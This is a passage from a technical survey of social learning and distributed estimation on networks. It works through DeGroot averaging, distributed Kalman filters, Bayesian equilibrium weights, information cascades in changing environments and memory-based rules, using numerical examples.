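where the sum runs over all N eigenvalues λᵢ of W. The first term is the cost of missed innovations and the second is signal noise. Under the shared-signal rule, each term in the sum is also multiplied by λᵢ², which is never more than 1.

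Only the shared-signal rule reaches the optimal error. In a very large group where everyone averages everyone equally, all the eigenvalues except one are zero, so the noise term vanishes. With α = 1 and |a| < 1, the error variance is 1, as good as a central Kalman filter that receives every signal. The minimum is 1 instead of the last-state benchmark of 0.667 because agents make these forecasts before the next signal arrives. For a between 1 and 2, α has to stay below 1/a to keep the errors bounded, and even the shared-signal rule does worse than the central filter. At a = 1.5, its error variance cannot get below 1.33, while the central filter's is still 1.

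The private-signal rule does no better than fixed weights. In the running example its best forecast error is 1.65, the same as the fixed-response error of 0.805 carried forward one period (0.81 × 0.805 + 1). For a random walk with σ² = 1, Shahrampour and colleagues get 1.55 in a large complete network and 1.62 in a large star or ring. A lone Kalman filter also has a forecast error of 1.62, so in these stars and rings the links do not improve forecasts in the limit. Shahrampour and colleagues call their results a noticeable improvement on the upper bound of 2 from Acemoglu and colleagues.

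### Filters with designed weights

Engineers can choose every weight in advance, and many of their designs are versions of a scheme called consensus plus innovations. Each agent moves its forecast towards its neighbours' forecasts (consensus), moves it towards its own new measurement (innovations), and projects it one period ahead. Earlier distributed Kalman filters often ran many rounds of averaging between measurements. The survey *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) describes using a single round as a compromise between accuracy and communication.

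Das and Moura compute the weights for their single-round filter before it starts, using the covariances of all the agents' errors. This requires knowing the whole network and every agent's measurement model, but no agent has to observe the whole state. In their simulations, the filter's mean squared error was about 3 decibels lower than their earlier filter's, or roughly half as large. This closed half the gap to a central Kalman filter. They attribute the rest of the gap to lag, since the state keeps changing while information spreads.

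*Steady State Distributed Kalman Filter* (Rego, 2026) simplifies the approach further. It calculates in advance how the error covariances of all agents would evolve if each agent always combined its neighbours' estimates using the weights best for itself. Once the covariances stop changing, the weights are fixed, and the agents exchange only estimates from then on. Rego tested this on a ring of 20 sensors, all but one of which measured only differences between adjacent quantities. The error with fixed weights was smaller than that of a consensus-based Kalman filter and nearly as small as with weights recomputed every period. There is no proof that the calculation always converges, though it did so in ten random trials, after 36 to 124 steps.

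Rego also describes the result as optimal among all fixed weights, which is too strong. In the running example, the procedure gives each agent an own-signal weight of 0.41 and an error variance of 0.821, but a common weight of 0.46 lowers the variance to 0.805. The procedure finds the weights that are best for each agent given what the others do, and these are not the best for the group.

Perez Salesa, Aldana-López and Sagüés (2025), in *A Note on Optimal Distributed State Estimation for Linear Time-Varying Systems*, prove that a distributed filter in continuous time can match a central one as closely as one likes, even when the state's dynamics change. The agents first agree on how much information the whole network's measurements contain, which takes a bounded time. Each agent can then calculate the central filter's error covariance. The agents also pull their estimates towards their neighbours',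 and as this pull grows stronger, every agent's error covariance approaches the central filter's. The pull strength that guarantees stability is inversely proportional to the network's algebraic connectivity, the continuous-time counterpart of the spectral gap.

This is consistent with the floor that delay sets in the running example. Perez Salesa and colleagues point out that continuous communication allows any number of messages in any interval. In discrete time, a message may need up to N steps to cross a network of N agents, and a stronger pull requires shorter steps.

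In *Distributed State Estimation for Discrete-time LTI Systems*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a "design trilemma" for agents who exchange one estimate per period. Existing methods always need more than the minimum of at least one of what the agents observe, how much they communicate, and how well the network connects them. Their example has a state with five components that grow by factors of up to 10 per period, and five nodes that each measure one component. On a network where removing any link would cut some node off, their algorithm found no working weights. It succeeded when they either gave one node a second measurement or added one link.

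However, working weights do exist for the original network, and the search failed to find them. The five components don't influence one another, so for each component a node cannot measure, it can copy the estimate of a neighbour one link closer to the node that does, and multiply it by that component's growth factor. Without noise, which the model leaves out, all errors disappear within five periods. With noise, the design is still stable but very inaccurate, since each extra link multiplies the error variance of the fastest-growing component by 100. The trilemma is therefore better read as a trade-off in accuracy than as a limit on what is possible.

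### Where to place the informed agents

If an informed agent's estimate has error variance E, an agent k links away who relays it has error variance

a²ᵏE + 1 + a² + … + a²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾.

In the running example, where one informed agent runs a Kalman filter with error variance 0.936, this gives error variances of 1.76 at one link, 2.42 at two and 2.96 at three. At two links, relayed estimates are less accurate than a raw private signal, which has error variance 2.

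Suppose seven agents stand in a line and we can give a signal to one of them. The middle agent is the best choice, with an average error variance of 2.18 across the line. With two signals, the best choice no longer includes the middle agent. Giving them to the second and sixth agents achieves the minimum of 1.62, while any pair that includes the middle agent gives at least 1.79.

Control theorists call this problem leader selection. Leaders observe a reference signal, and followers rely on the network. *Robustness and Centrality in Markov-switching Networks* (Cen, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) extends joint centrality, a measure of how well a set of leaders performs together, to networks that switch at random between several patterns of links. In its simulations, switching sometimes made the group more accurate than a fixed network did. But the reference signal in the paper is constant, so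 the errors come from noise, not lag. Distance from the leaders should matter more for a moving state than it does in this model.

When agents see different parts of the state, the first question in sensor placement is which parts at least one agent must measure. Doostmohammadian and Khan show that, if F meets their condition on zeros, the crucial measurements are of groups of components that influence one another but nothing outside the group. Agents can infer other components from later readings of what those components influence. Readings outside a group that influences nothing beyond itself can't reveal its state, so at least one agent must observe the group directly.

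A designer can also choose where to place links. For the shared-signal rule, Shahrampour and colleagues show that removing a link never lowers the average error, provided that W has no negative eigenvalues and a is below 1/α. Their analysis suggests that the most useful new link joins two agents who rely heavily on themselves and have few neighbours in common. *Joint Estimation and Network Configuration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats links as a scarce resource and uses an auction-based algorithm to choose which links to use, how much data each one carries and how strongly agents respond to their neighbours. It compares networks by a worst-case bound on the steady-state error that accounts for measurement error, delay and rounding in the messages.

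## Weights chosen by Bayes' rule

In the rules so far, the weights were either a fixed habit or the result of an engineer's calculation. In the model of Dasaratha and colleagues, each agent picks the weights that make its own estimate as accurate as possible, given how everyone else forms theirs. The resulting rule looks much like the DeGroot rule with a private signal added, except that some weights can be negative.

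### The model

A series of short-lived agents passes through each position in the network. Each agent arrives m periods before it makes its estimate, where m is its memory. It watches its neighbours' estimates for those m periods, receives one private signal about the current state, announces its estimate and leaves. In the labour-market example, each cohort of students takes over the previous cohort's positions. A position can be its own neighbour, in which case the agent also sees its predecessor's estimate.

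Signal precision may differ between positions but not over time. All noise is normally distributed, and every agent knows the network, the persistence ρ and the precision of everyone's signals. An agent's loss is the squared gap between its estimate and the state, so its best estimate is the expected value of the state given what it has seen. Each agent acts only once and cares only about its own accuracy, so it has no reason to adjust its estimate to help later agents.

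Each agent therefore faces an ordinary statistical problem, but its data depend on how the others solve theirs. *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, describes this as a set of Kalman filters in Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own rule.

Agents again have no prior belief about the state. A normal prior would only mix a known constant into every estimate, and neighbours could undo that. The calculations below assume a memory of one period. The method is the same for a longer memory, except that older estimates become extra observations.

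### From observations to weights

Let V be the table of error variances and covariances of last period's estimates. (For fixed weights this table was C(t), but C means something else here.) An agent computes its weights from V in four steps.

1. It multiplies each neighbour's estimate by ρ to get a forecast of the current state.
2. It works out how the errors of these forecasts vary together. Every forecast misses the same innovation, which has variance 1, so the covariance between the errors of forecasts j and k is ρ²Vⱼₖ + 1.
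3. It adds its private signal, whose error has variance σ² and is independent of the rest. This gives the table C, with ρ²V + 11ᵀ in one block (restricted to the agent's neighbours), σ² in the last diagonal entry, and zeros elsewhere.
4. It chooses the weights, adding up to 1, that minimise the error variance of the weighted average.

At the minimum, every source's error must have the same covariance with the error of the final estimate. If one source's covariance were lower, shifting some weight towards that source would make the estimate more accurate. Only one set of weights meets this condition:

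weights = 1ᵀC⁻¹ / (1ᵀC⁻¹1).

The numerator contains the column sums of C⁻¹, the inverse of C, and the denominator is their total. The error variance of the estimate is 1 divided by that total. If all the errors were independent, C would be diagonal and each source's weight would be proportional to its precision.

### Two neighbours and one signal

Suppose an agent in the running example (ρ = 0.9, σ² = 2) has two neighbours. Neighbour 1's last estimate had error variance 0.8, neighbour 2's had 1.6, and the covariance between their errors was 0.4. The entries of C are 0.81 × 0.8 + 1 = 1.648 for neighbour 1, 0.81 × 1.6 + 1 = 2.296 for neighbour 2, and 0.81 × 0.4 + 1 = 1.324 for the pair:

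| | Neighbour 1 | Neighbour 2 | Own signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour 1 | 1.648 | 1.324 | 0 |
| Neighbour 2 | 1.324 | 2.296 | 0 |
| Own signal | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The determinant of the neighbours' block is 1.648 × 2.296 − 1.324² = 2.031. The column sums of C⁻¹ are therefore (2.296 − 1.324)/2.031 = 0.479 for neighbour 1, (1.648 − 1.324)/2.031 = 0.160 for neighbour 2, and 1/2 for the signal. Dividing each by their total, 1.138, gives weights of 0.42, 0.14 and 0.44. The error variance is 1/1.138 = 0.879.

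We can also split the calculation in two. The agent first combines the neighbours' estimates into a social signal, its estimate of last period's state, and then combines that with its own signal. In the social signal, neighbour 2's weight is

(V₁₁ − V₁₂) / (V₁₁ + V₂₂ − 2V₁₂).

The persistence and the innovation no longer appear in the formula. The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two estimates, which is positive, so neighbour 2's weight is negative whenever the covariance exceeds neighbour 1's variance. The next table keeps the variances at 0.8 and 1.6 and changes only the covariance.

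| Covariance | Weight on neighbour 1 in the social signal | Weight on neighbour 2 in the social signal | Aggregation error | Final error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.835 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.879 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.904 |
| 1.0 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 0.70 | 0.879 |
| 1.1 | 2.50 | −1.50 | 0.35 | 0.782 |

Neighbour 2 becomes useless when the covariance reaches 0.8. Above 0.8 it becomes useful again, because the agent can use it to measure an error that both neighbours share. For example, the covariance could be 1.0 if both relied on the same outdated forecast, with 0.8 of the forecast's error in neighbour 1's estimate and 1.25 of it in neighbour 2's. If the agent takes 1.5 times the first estimate and subtracts half of the second, the result contains 0.575 of the forecast's error, compared with 0.8 in the first estimate alone. The neighbours'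 private noise contributes more error, but the total error still falls.

Two Bayesian neighbours who differ only in the precision of their signals never get negative weights. If each combines its signal optimally with the same forecast, the covariance of their errors cannot exceed the smaller of their error variances. With more neighbours, negative weights appear because averaging removes private noise and leaves mostly the shared error.

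The group size needed for negative weights follows from a formula in the paper's *Online Appendix* (2023). Suppose everyone sees everyone, half the group has signals with error variance 2, and the other half has noisier signals. In a group of four, agents put negative weight on the noisier half once its error variance exceeds about 5.6. The threshold is about 2.9 in a group of ten, and it is 2.01 in a group of 600.

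### From one period's covariances to the next

Once the agents have chosen their weights, the recursion for fixed weights turns V into the next table of errors, but the weights now depend on V as well. Dasaratha and colleagues write Φ for the whole map from one period's table to the next. Φ does not depend on any signal or estimate, so anyone who knows the precisions and the network can work out all the weights in advance.

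In the very large group of the running example, every agent has the same error variance and every pair has the same covariance, so Φ reduces to a calculation with two numbers. The next table shows this calculation from two opposite starting points. In one, the agents' errors in period 0 are independent because everyone has reported a raw signal. In the other, all the agents share the same error, which has variance 2.

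| Period | Independent start: own-signal weight | Error variance | Covariance | Shared start: own-signal weight | Error variance | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.000 | 0 | – | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.567 | 1.134 | 0.491 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.810 | 0.482 | 0.411 | 0.823 | 0.484 |
| 3 | 0.410 | 0.820 | 0.484 | 0.410 | 0.821 | 0.484 |
| Long run | 0.410 | 0.821 | 0.484 | 0.410 | 0.821 | 0.484 |

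In period 1, agents who have seen a large number of raw signals know last period's state and put only a third of their weight on their own new signal. In period 2, the neighbours' estimates contain old information, so agents rely more on their own signals, which makes their estimates fresher for the next period. The two effects balance when agents put a weight of 0.41 on their own signals, where their choices reproduce the covariances that led to them. Rego's procedure reaches this same stationary equilibrium, so it is not the best rule for the group.

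### Does an equilibrium always exist?

In an arbitrary network, the equilibrium condition is a system of polynomial equations, usually of high degree. Dasaratha and colleagues can't solve the system by hand except in very simple cases, but they prove that a solution exists.

The proof first bounds the errors. Any agent who chooses its weights well is at least as accurate as its own signal and at most as accurate as someone who knows last period's state, so in the running example its error variance lies between 0.667 and 2. The covariances are bounded too, because a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations in absolute value. The tables within these bounds form a closed set that also contains the average of any two of its members, and Φ maps every table in the set to a table in the set. Φ is also continuous, because the weights could jump only if two neighbours had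 exactly the same error, and the private noise in every estimate prevents this.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that any continuous map from such a set into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. Here that point is a table of covariances that Φ maps to itself, and the weights agents choose in response to it are the equilibrium weights. Dasaratha and colleagues then check that agents who had always used these weights would have these covariances.

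Brouwer's theorem does not rule out several equilibria. Dasaratha and colleagues prove that there is only one if m = 1 and any two agents seen by the same observer have the same neighbours. This covers a network where everyone sees everyone, and also one with two groups whose members see only the other group. They show that Φ then shrinks the distance between any two starting points. (The printed proof holds the neighbours' own-signal weights fixed when it calculates how fast the distance shrinks, although these weights change too. The conclusion still holds if we let them adjust.)

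For other networks, we don't know whether the equilibrium is unique. In numerical examples Φ did not always shrink distances, but applying it repeatedly led to the same equilibrium from every starting point, and Dasaratha and colleagues never found a network with two equilibria. If the process has a first period, there is exactly one Nash equilibrium path, because the first agents can use only their signals and each later generation responds to the one before. But nobody has proved that the covariances settle down in every network, so although an equilibrium with constant weights always exists, we don't know that every group would reach one.

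### Where the DeGroot rule comes from

Economists have long used the DeGroot rule because it is easy to work with, but have criticised it for lacking a foundation in rational behaviour. Bayes' rule gives shrinking weights when the quantity is fixed, but when the quantity keeps changing, old evidence loses value as fast as new evidence arrives. In a stationary equilibrium the agents face the same problem every period, so they choose the same weights each time.

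The resemblance to DeGroot therefore follows from the model rather than being assumed. Dasaratha and colleagues suggest that people may average with constant weights in other settings because they learned to do so in steadily changing ones, where it is closer to optimal. But their argument supports one particular set of constant weights, which depends on the covariances in the network, and does not justify equal weights or a rule that all weights must be positive.

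An agent can choose its weights without knowing the whole network. It needs ρ and the precision of its own signal, along with the error variances and covariances of its neighbours' estimates. If past states eventually become known, as they do for wages or GDP, it can estimate the variances and covariances from old records, much as in a linear regression. That could take a lot of data. People in the Indian village networks that Dasaratha and colleagues use in their simulations have an average of 19 neighbours, and the estimates of 19 neighbours have 190 variances and covariances.

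Mistakes about covariances can greatly increase an agent's aggregation error, especially when they lead it to subtract a neighbour's estimate. Suppose the agent with two neighbours believes that their covariance is 1.0 when it is really 0.4. It uses weights of 1.5 and −0.5, and its error is 1.6 instead of the 0.7 that the right weights would give. The opposite mistake, using weights of 0.75 and 0.25 when the covariance is really 1.0, raises the error only to 0.925.

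### What the linear rule depends on

With normal noise, the expected value of the state given the observations is a weighted sum of them, so no other rule can do better than the weights above. For other kinds of noise, these weights are still the best linear rule, because their derivation uses only variances and covariances, but a nonlinear rule may do better. For example, if signals sometimes fail badly, a Bayesian would give less weight to an estimate far from all the others, which is impossible with constant weights.

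The agents also have to know how precise everyone's signals are. Otherwise they would learn about precision from the estimates, giving less weight to a neighbour whose estimates were repeatedly far from the rest, so the weights would depend on the data. Dasaratha and colleagues say that known precisions make the model much easier to solve, and leave unknown precisions for future work.

Finally, estimates have to be able to take any value. A neighbour's estimate then reveals exactly the neighbour's expected value of the state, and even a weak signal changes that estimate a little. In the running example, no agent gives its own signal a weight below 1/3, because a forecast from old estimates can't have an error variance below 1. New information therefore enters the network in every period. It may not if people see only which of two actions their neighbours took.

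### Two states and two actions

Models with two actions produce information cascades, in which people rationally ignore their own signals and do what others did. In *Social learning in a changing world*, Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998) study how long cascades last if the state can change. People act one after another, each seeing all earlier actions and a private signal that is correct with probability α. After each action, the state switches with probability ε. If the public belief in one state, based on earlier actions alone, is above α, a single contrary signal cannot outweigh it and a cascade begins.

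Suppose α = 0.7, ε = 0.05, and the first two people both get signals for state 1 and act on them. Allowing for a possible switch, the third person's belief in state 1 before seeing a signal is 0.80. That is above 0.7, so the third person chooses action 1 whatever the signal, and later people learn nothing from that action. Each further period then pulls the belief towards one half, because the state may have switched. The fourth to seventh people start with beliefs of 0.77, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.696. The last is below 0.7, so the seventh person follows their own signal again.

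If the state could not change, the belief would stay above 0.7 and the cascade would never end. With ε = 0.05, no cascade can cover more than five people, and with ε = 0.01 the limit is 26. Moscarini and colleagues prove that every cascade ends in finite time, and that cascades on a single action arise only if ε is below α(1−α), which is 0.21 here. If ε is between 1/4 and 3/4, no cascade of any kind starts, because information goes out of date too quickly.

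The possibility that the state has changed can break a cascade even if it hasn't. In an example in the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), there is a 5% chance that the state has switched after the hundredth person. The next person then follows their own signal, and the chance that the group eventually settles on the opposite action is a little over 9%. Huang (2022), in *Action Volatility in a Changing World*, similarly finds that when the state can change in any period, actions change more often than the state in the long run, but less often than private signals.

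In *Stationary Social Learning in a Changing Environment*, Levy, Pęski and Vieille (2024) look for a steady state, as Dasaratha and colleagues do, but keep two states and two actions. In each period a large new generation arrives. Each agent sees a few randomly chosen actions from the previous period and can pay for a signal about the current state. If the state is fixed, seeing two past actions is enough for the whole population to eventually choose correctly.

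This result fails if there is any chance of change, however small. If a correct choice is worth 1, and signals take two values, are correct 70% of the time and cost 0.05, the equilibrium payoff is 0.65 whether agents see two past actions, one or none. An agent gets the same payoff by buying a signal and ignoring everyone else.

Levy and colleagues explain this by supposing that agents bought signals only when the two actions they saw disagreed, and otherwise copied. If nearly everyone chose the same action, the number choosing the other one would be multiplied by about 1.4 in each period when that action was correct, and by about 0.6 when it was wrong. After one period of each, the minority would be 0.84 times its original size. Over many switches of the state it would die out, and the population would stay with one action permanently. Past actions would then carry no information about the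 state, and nobody would have a reason to copy them. So in equilibrium, past actions never become so reliable that agents who see two matching ones would strictly prefer to copy without a signal.

Larger samples do not necessarily help. If the state rarely changes, most agents choose the same action at any given time, and after a switch the population stays with the old action for a while before moving quickly to the new one. When signals are precise enough, learning remains incomplete however many past actions agents see, because those actions are too closely correlated. As a counterpart to negative weights, an agent who sees one dissenting action in an otherwise unanimous sample should take it as evidence that the dissenter is right.

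If signals are free and occasionally strong enough to outweigh any prior belief, however, learning becomes complete as changes of state become rare. A 2022 version of the paper shows that even when signals are costly, a planner who could dictate everyone's strategy would get close to the best possible payoff, with only a small fraction of agents buying signals. The loss arises because agents ignore the value of their information to others, as they also do in the model with continuous estimates.

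A network's structure can prevent all its agents from settling on the same action. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2023) studies Bayesian agents who choose between two actions and also gain from matching their neighbours. Agents always see the actions and payoffs of neighbours they are strongly linked to, but receive information through weak links only occasionally. If the better action changes often enough, a network with only strong links does little better than random choice, because everyone settles on one action and nobody discovers that the other has become better. The best network has one large, strongly linked community with weak links to many small ones, some of which are still trying the other action.

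## Identical signals: why a large crowd stays behind

In the running example, Bayesian agents who announce continuous estimates settle at an error variance of 0.821, compared with a last-state benchmark of 0.667. More neighbours cannot close this gap, since the network is already unlimited. The private signals contain enough information to close it, because the average of last period's signals would give last period's state exactly. The gap remains because all the neighbours have equally precise signals and therefore use them in the same way.

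### Every neighbour offers the same mixture

When everyone sees everyone, all agents have the same social signal. Multiplying it by 0.9 gives them all the same forecast F of the current state θ. Each agent then adds its own signal:

estimate = 0.41 × own signal + 0.59 × F.

One period later, the next generation sees these estimates and wants to recover θ. Averaging a very large number of them cancels the private noise and leaves 0.41θ + 0.59F. The new generation knows neither θ nor F, so it has one equation with two unknowns.

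Negative weights don't help here. The weights have to add up to 1 for the estimate to be right on average, and every neighbour's estimate contains 0.59F, so the total contains 0.59F whatever the individual weights are and however many neighbours there are. Unequal weights only let in more private noise, so the newcomers can do no better than take the plain average.

### Solving for the equilibrium

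Dasaratha and colleagues describe the equilibrium of a very large group with two equations, where V is each agent's error variance and K is the covariance between any two agents' errors.

1. Averaging removes everything except the error that all neighbours share. The aggregation error, which is the expected squared error of the social signal, therefore equals K.
2. Carrying the social signal forward one period gives a forecast with error variance P = ρ²K + 1.
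3. Combining the forecast with a private signal gives V = 1/(1/σ² + 1/P), with weight V/P on the forecast.
4. Two agents' errors have only the forecast in common, so K = (V/P)² × P = V²/P.

With σ² = 2, the third step becomes V = 2P/(P + 2), and the fourth becomes K = 4P/(P + 2)². Putting this into P = 0.81K + 1 and clearing the fraction leaves

P³ + 3P² − 3.24P − 4 = 0.

The signs of the coefficients change only once, so the equation has exactly one positive root, P = 1.392. The covariance is then 0.392/0.81 = 0.484, the own-signal weight is 1.392/3.392 = 0.41, and the error variance is 0.821.

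An aggregation error of 0.484 is large, since an agent who saw five neighbours' raw signals from last period would have an error of 2/5 = 0.4. Those five signals would be more useful than the estimates of an unlimited crowd.

### Networks in which all neighbours are alike

Dasaratha and colleagues' Proposition 2 assumes that all signals are equally precise and that agents see only last period's estimates. It covers every network in which any two agents seen by the same observer have the same neighbours, and in which every agent observes every other, directly or through other agents. In equilibrium, each agent's aggregation error stays above some positive number that is the same for networks of every size.

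The proof begins with the fact that such networks have only one equilibrium. If an agent treated two identical neighbours differently, swapping their names would produce a second equilibrium. So every agent must weight its neighbours equally, and each social signal is a plain average.

If the aggregation error were very small, agents in the running example would put about two thirds of their weight on their social signals. These signals contain nothing from the current period, so they miss the latest innovation, which has variance 1. Anyone who averages the agents' estimates a period later therefore misses two thirds of that innovation. This alone adds (2/3)² = 0.44 to the aggregation error, so the error cannot be very small. With σ² = 2, the error must be at least 0.35 by this argument, and its equilibrium value in a very large group is 0.484.

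The two equations also hold for every other network covered by the proposition, as long as all agents' numbers of neighbours grow without limit. The 2019 version of the paper extends them to random networks in which any two agents are linked with the same fixed probability. Dasaratha and colleagues prove there that, whatever the probability, the network almost certainly has an equilibrium with the same variances and covariances as it grows, but they do not show that this equilibrium is the only one.

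### How large the loss can get

In the running example, the crowd's error variance is 23% above the benchmark. Corollary 2 in the same paper shows that this loss has no upper limit. As signals become very weak and the persistence ρ approaches 1, the equilibrium error variance on a complete network grows without bound for any group size, while the benchmark, 1/(1 + 1/σ²), stays below 1.

The proof uses the noise and lag terms of the error curve for fixed weights. If agents keep a substantial weight on their own signals as the signals weaken, the noise term w²σ² grows without limit. If they let the weight shrink to zero, the lag term approaches 1/(1−ρ²), which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. The proof needs both weakening signals and ρ approaching 1. At ρ = 0.9 the lag term can never exceed 5.26, so the equilibrium error variance can't either.

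For a random walk (ρ = 1), solving the two equations for different signal variances gives the third column below.

| Signal variance σ² | Lone Kalman filter | Unlimited crowd, Bayesian equilibrium | Unlimited crowd, best common weight | Last-state benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 2.10 | 1.86 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 9.51 | 6.94 | 4.79 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 31.1 | 22.2 | 11.2 | 1.00 |

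With weak signals, the lone filter's error variance grows like the square root of σ², and the equilibrium crowd's error variance grows like the square root of σ²/2. A lone filter would match the crowd if it received two signals per period instead of one. So the crowd, however large, helps each member about as much as one extra signal per period.

The fourth column shows that much of the loss comes from how the agents choose their weights. For a random walk with σ² = 1, Frongillo and colleagues found that a large group in equilibrium has an error variance of 0.555, hardly worse than the 0.550 of the best common weight. But the gap widens as signals weaken. At σ² = 1,000, equilibrium agents put a weight of only 0.022 on their own signals, because the group's average looks so much more accurate than a single reading. The group's information is then 44 periods old on average. The best common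 weight, 0.063, cuts that average age to 15 periods and halves the error variance.

### Different positions cannot replace different signals

Real networks are not symmetric, since some people have three neighbours and others have fifty. Someone with few neighbours has a poorer social signal and so relies more on their own information. These differences might give an observer the second equation.

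Dasaratha and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that neighbours' estimates are a poor substitute for raw signals. It covers any sequence of growing networks in which all private signals have the same variance σ² and no agent sees, or is seen by, more than d others, where d also grows. If agents saw d raw signals, their aggregation error would be σ²/d. In equilibrium, however, for any constant C, the fraction of agents whose aggregation error exceeds C/d doesn't shrink to zero as the networks grow, so these agents learn more slowly than raw signals would allow.

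The proof starts from the assumption that almost everyone does learn at that speed. These good learners then know last period's state nearly perfectly, so they put nearly the same weight on their own signals (1/3 in the running example). Their weights differ by at most order 1/d. An observer can still use these differences to cancel old information, but smaller differences require larger weights.

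Suppose half of an observer's neighbours put a weight of 0.34 on their own signals and the other half 0.33. Their estimates then contain 0.66 and 0.67 of the old forecast. To cancel it, the observer has to multiply the first group's average by 67 and subtract 66 times the second group's, which also magnifies the private noise. With 1,000 neighbours, the remaining noise has variance 4, compared with 0.002 for an average of 1,000 raw signals. As d grows, the differences between the neighbours' weights shrink and the observer's multipliers must grow, so the noise falls more slowly than 1/d. This contradicts the assumption that the agents learned at that speed.

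A small minority of poor learners might still weight their signals differently enough to be useful. But if that minority is a vanishing share of the population, some good learner sees very few of its members, and relying heavily on those few would add too much of their noise to the learner's estimate.

The theorem also covers agents who see their neighbours' estimates from any finite number of periods. Estimates from the oldest period to which such an agent gives substantial total weight contain only a third of that period's innovation, while newer estimates contain all of it. Since the weights add up to 1, their weighted sum always contains less than the full innovation.

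This result is weaker than Proposition 2 because it does not rule out networks in which aggregation errors go to zero slowly. But calculations on real networks suggest that position matters little in practice. Dasaratha and colleagues computed equilibria on the social networks of 43 Indian villages, with ρ = 0.9 and a signal variance of 2 for everyone. The aggregation error averaged 0.555, with a standard deviation of only 0.013 across villages. No village had a network favourable enough to bring it close to the benchmark.

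### A planner can make identical agents different

When signals are identical, no agent has a reason to behave differently from the others. Good learning is still possible, because a planner who chose everyone's weights could make the agents behave differently.

Dasaratha and colleagues construct such weights for a complete network. In the running example, the planner tells half the agents to put slightly more than the benchmark's 1/3 on their own signals and the other half slightly less, for instance 0.383 and 0.283. In a very large group, the averages of the two halves are then

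0.383θ + 0.617F and 0.283θ + 0.717F.

The next generation can solve these two different equations. Multiplying the first average by 7.17 and subtracting 6.17 times the second leaves only θ, so everyone now knows last period's state. The only drawback is that their own-signal weights are slightly off. The error variance is 0.674 instead of 0.667, still far below the equilibrium's 0.821.

Frongillo and colleagues' proof that fixed weights cannot reach the benchmark doesn't apply here, because the weights in that proof are never negative. The planner's method needs many agents, since the large multipliers magnify noise. With 600 agents, the weights above give an average error variance of about 0.70. With 100 agents, the planner should set the two groups' weights further apart, at 0.433 and 0.233, which gives a variance of about 0.74. At around 30 agents, even the best separation is no better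 than the equilibrium.

Agents would not keep to this arrangement on their own, because its benefit goes entirely to later agents. Once everyone knows last period's state, any single agent can lower its error variance slightly, from 0.674 to 0.667, by going back to a weight of 1/3. If all of them do so, the two equations become one again.

*The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) studies long-lived agents who repeatedly observe one another's actions, and measures learning by how quickly the probability of a wrong choice vanishes. The slowest learner's speed has an upper bound that does not depend on the network's size or structure, or on how the agents behave. Even a planner cannot exceed this bound, because actions that reveal more information are often worse choices. With continuous estimates, agents can reveal more information with almost no loss, so the failure comes from their incentives.

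### Remembering one number

Agents can also escape the problem without a planner if they live for more than one period and have some memory. In Frongillo and colleagues' penultimate prediction rule, each agent carries one number from period to period, its best estimate of the previous period's state. This number differs from the estimate that the agent announces because it leaves out the agent's newest signal. Multiplying it by ρ gives the F that newcomers lack.

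Suppose everyone in the running example remembers that the state two periods ago was 10, so everyone forecast 9 for the following period. The state rose to 12 instead. Each agent gave a weight of 1/3 to its own signal and 2/3 to the forecast, so the average estimate was 12/3 + 2 × 9/3 = 10. An agent that sees only this average cannot work out the state, but one that also remembers the forecast can calculate it exactly as 3 × 10 − 2 × 9 = 12. It stores 12 for next time, multiplies it by 0.9 to get a new forecast, and combines that forecast with its new signal.

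In smaller groups the agents do not learn the state exactly, but Frongillo and colleagues prove that on a complete network the rule is as accurate as if every agent knew all signals from all earlier periods. This is because all agents have the same remembered number, so each can subtract it from every neighbour's estimate to recover that neighbour's raw signal. The proof is for a random walk, and it carries over to a ρ below 1 if agents multiply the remembered number by ρ. For different group sizes in the running example, the table compares the rule with the Bayesian equilibrium of agents who have no memory of this kind.

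| Agents | Equilibrium without the remembered number | Penultimate prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| 2 | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| 10 | 0.831 | 0.725 |
| 100 | 0.822 | 0.674 |
| Unlimited | 0.821 | 0.667 |

Increasing the number of agents from 10 to 100 lowers the error variance by about 1% without the remembered number, but with it, the same increase removes nearly all of the remaining gap to the benchmark.

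The rule is fragile because it depends on all agents remembering the same number. An error that they all share cancels in the next subtraction. But if one agent's memory is off by 0.1 while the others are correct, its next remembered number is off by −0.18, because the rule subtracts 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 times the mistake. The size of the mistake grows by this factor each period and reaches 1.9 after five periods. In an incomplete network, agents have different neighbours and so remember different numbers, and no agent can subtract a neighbour's number exactly. Frongillo and colleagues claim optimality only for complete networks.

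This rule does not contradict Theorem 2, even though the theorem applies to any network and any finite memory. In the theorem, "memory" means a window of past estimates that neighbours announced, and agents leave after making one estimate. The number remembered under this rule is never announced, and it sums up everything since the process began.

To see why a window is not enough, suppose that everyone did know last period's state, and let A(t) be the average estimate in period t. In the running example,

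θ(t−1) = 3A(t−1) − 1.8θ(t−2).

A long-lived agent remembers θ(t−2), but an agent with a finite window has to work it out from A(t−2), which requires θ(t−3), and so on until the window ends. Each step back multiplies the absolute value of the coefficient on the remaining unknown state by ρσ². Here that value is 1.8 after one step, 3.24 after two and 5.83 after three, so looking further back makes the problem worse. If signals are precise enough for ρσ² to be below 1, the coefficient shrinks instead, but no finite window reduces it to zero. The group could avoid the problem if each departing agent passed its social signal to its successor as well as announcing its estimate.

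## Different signals: how neighbours' differences separate new information from old

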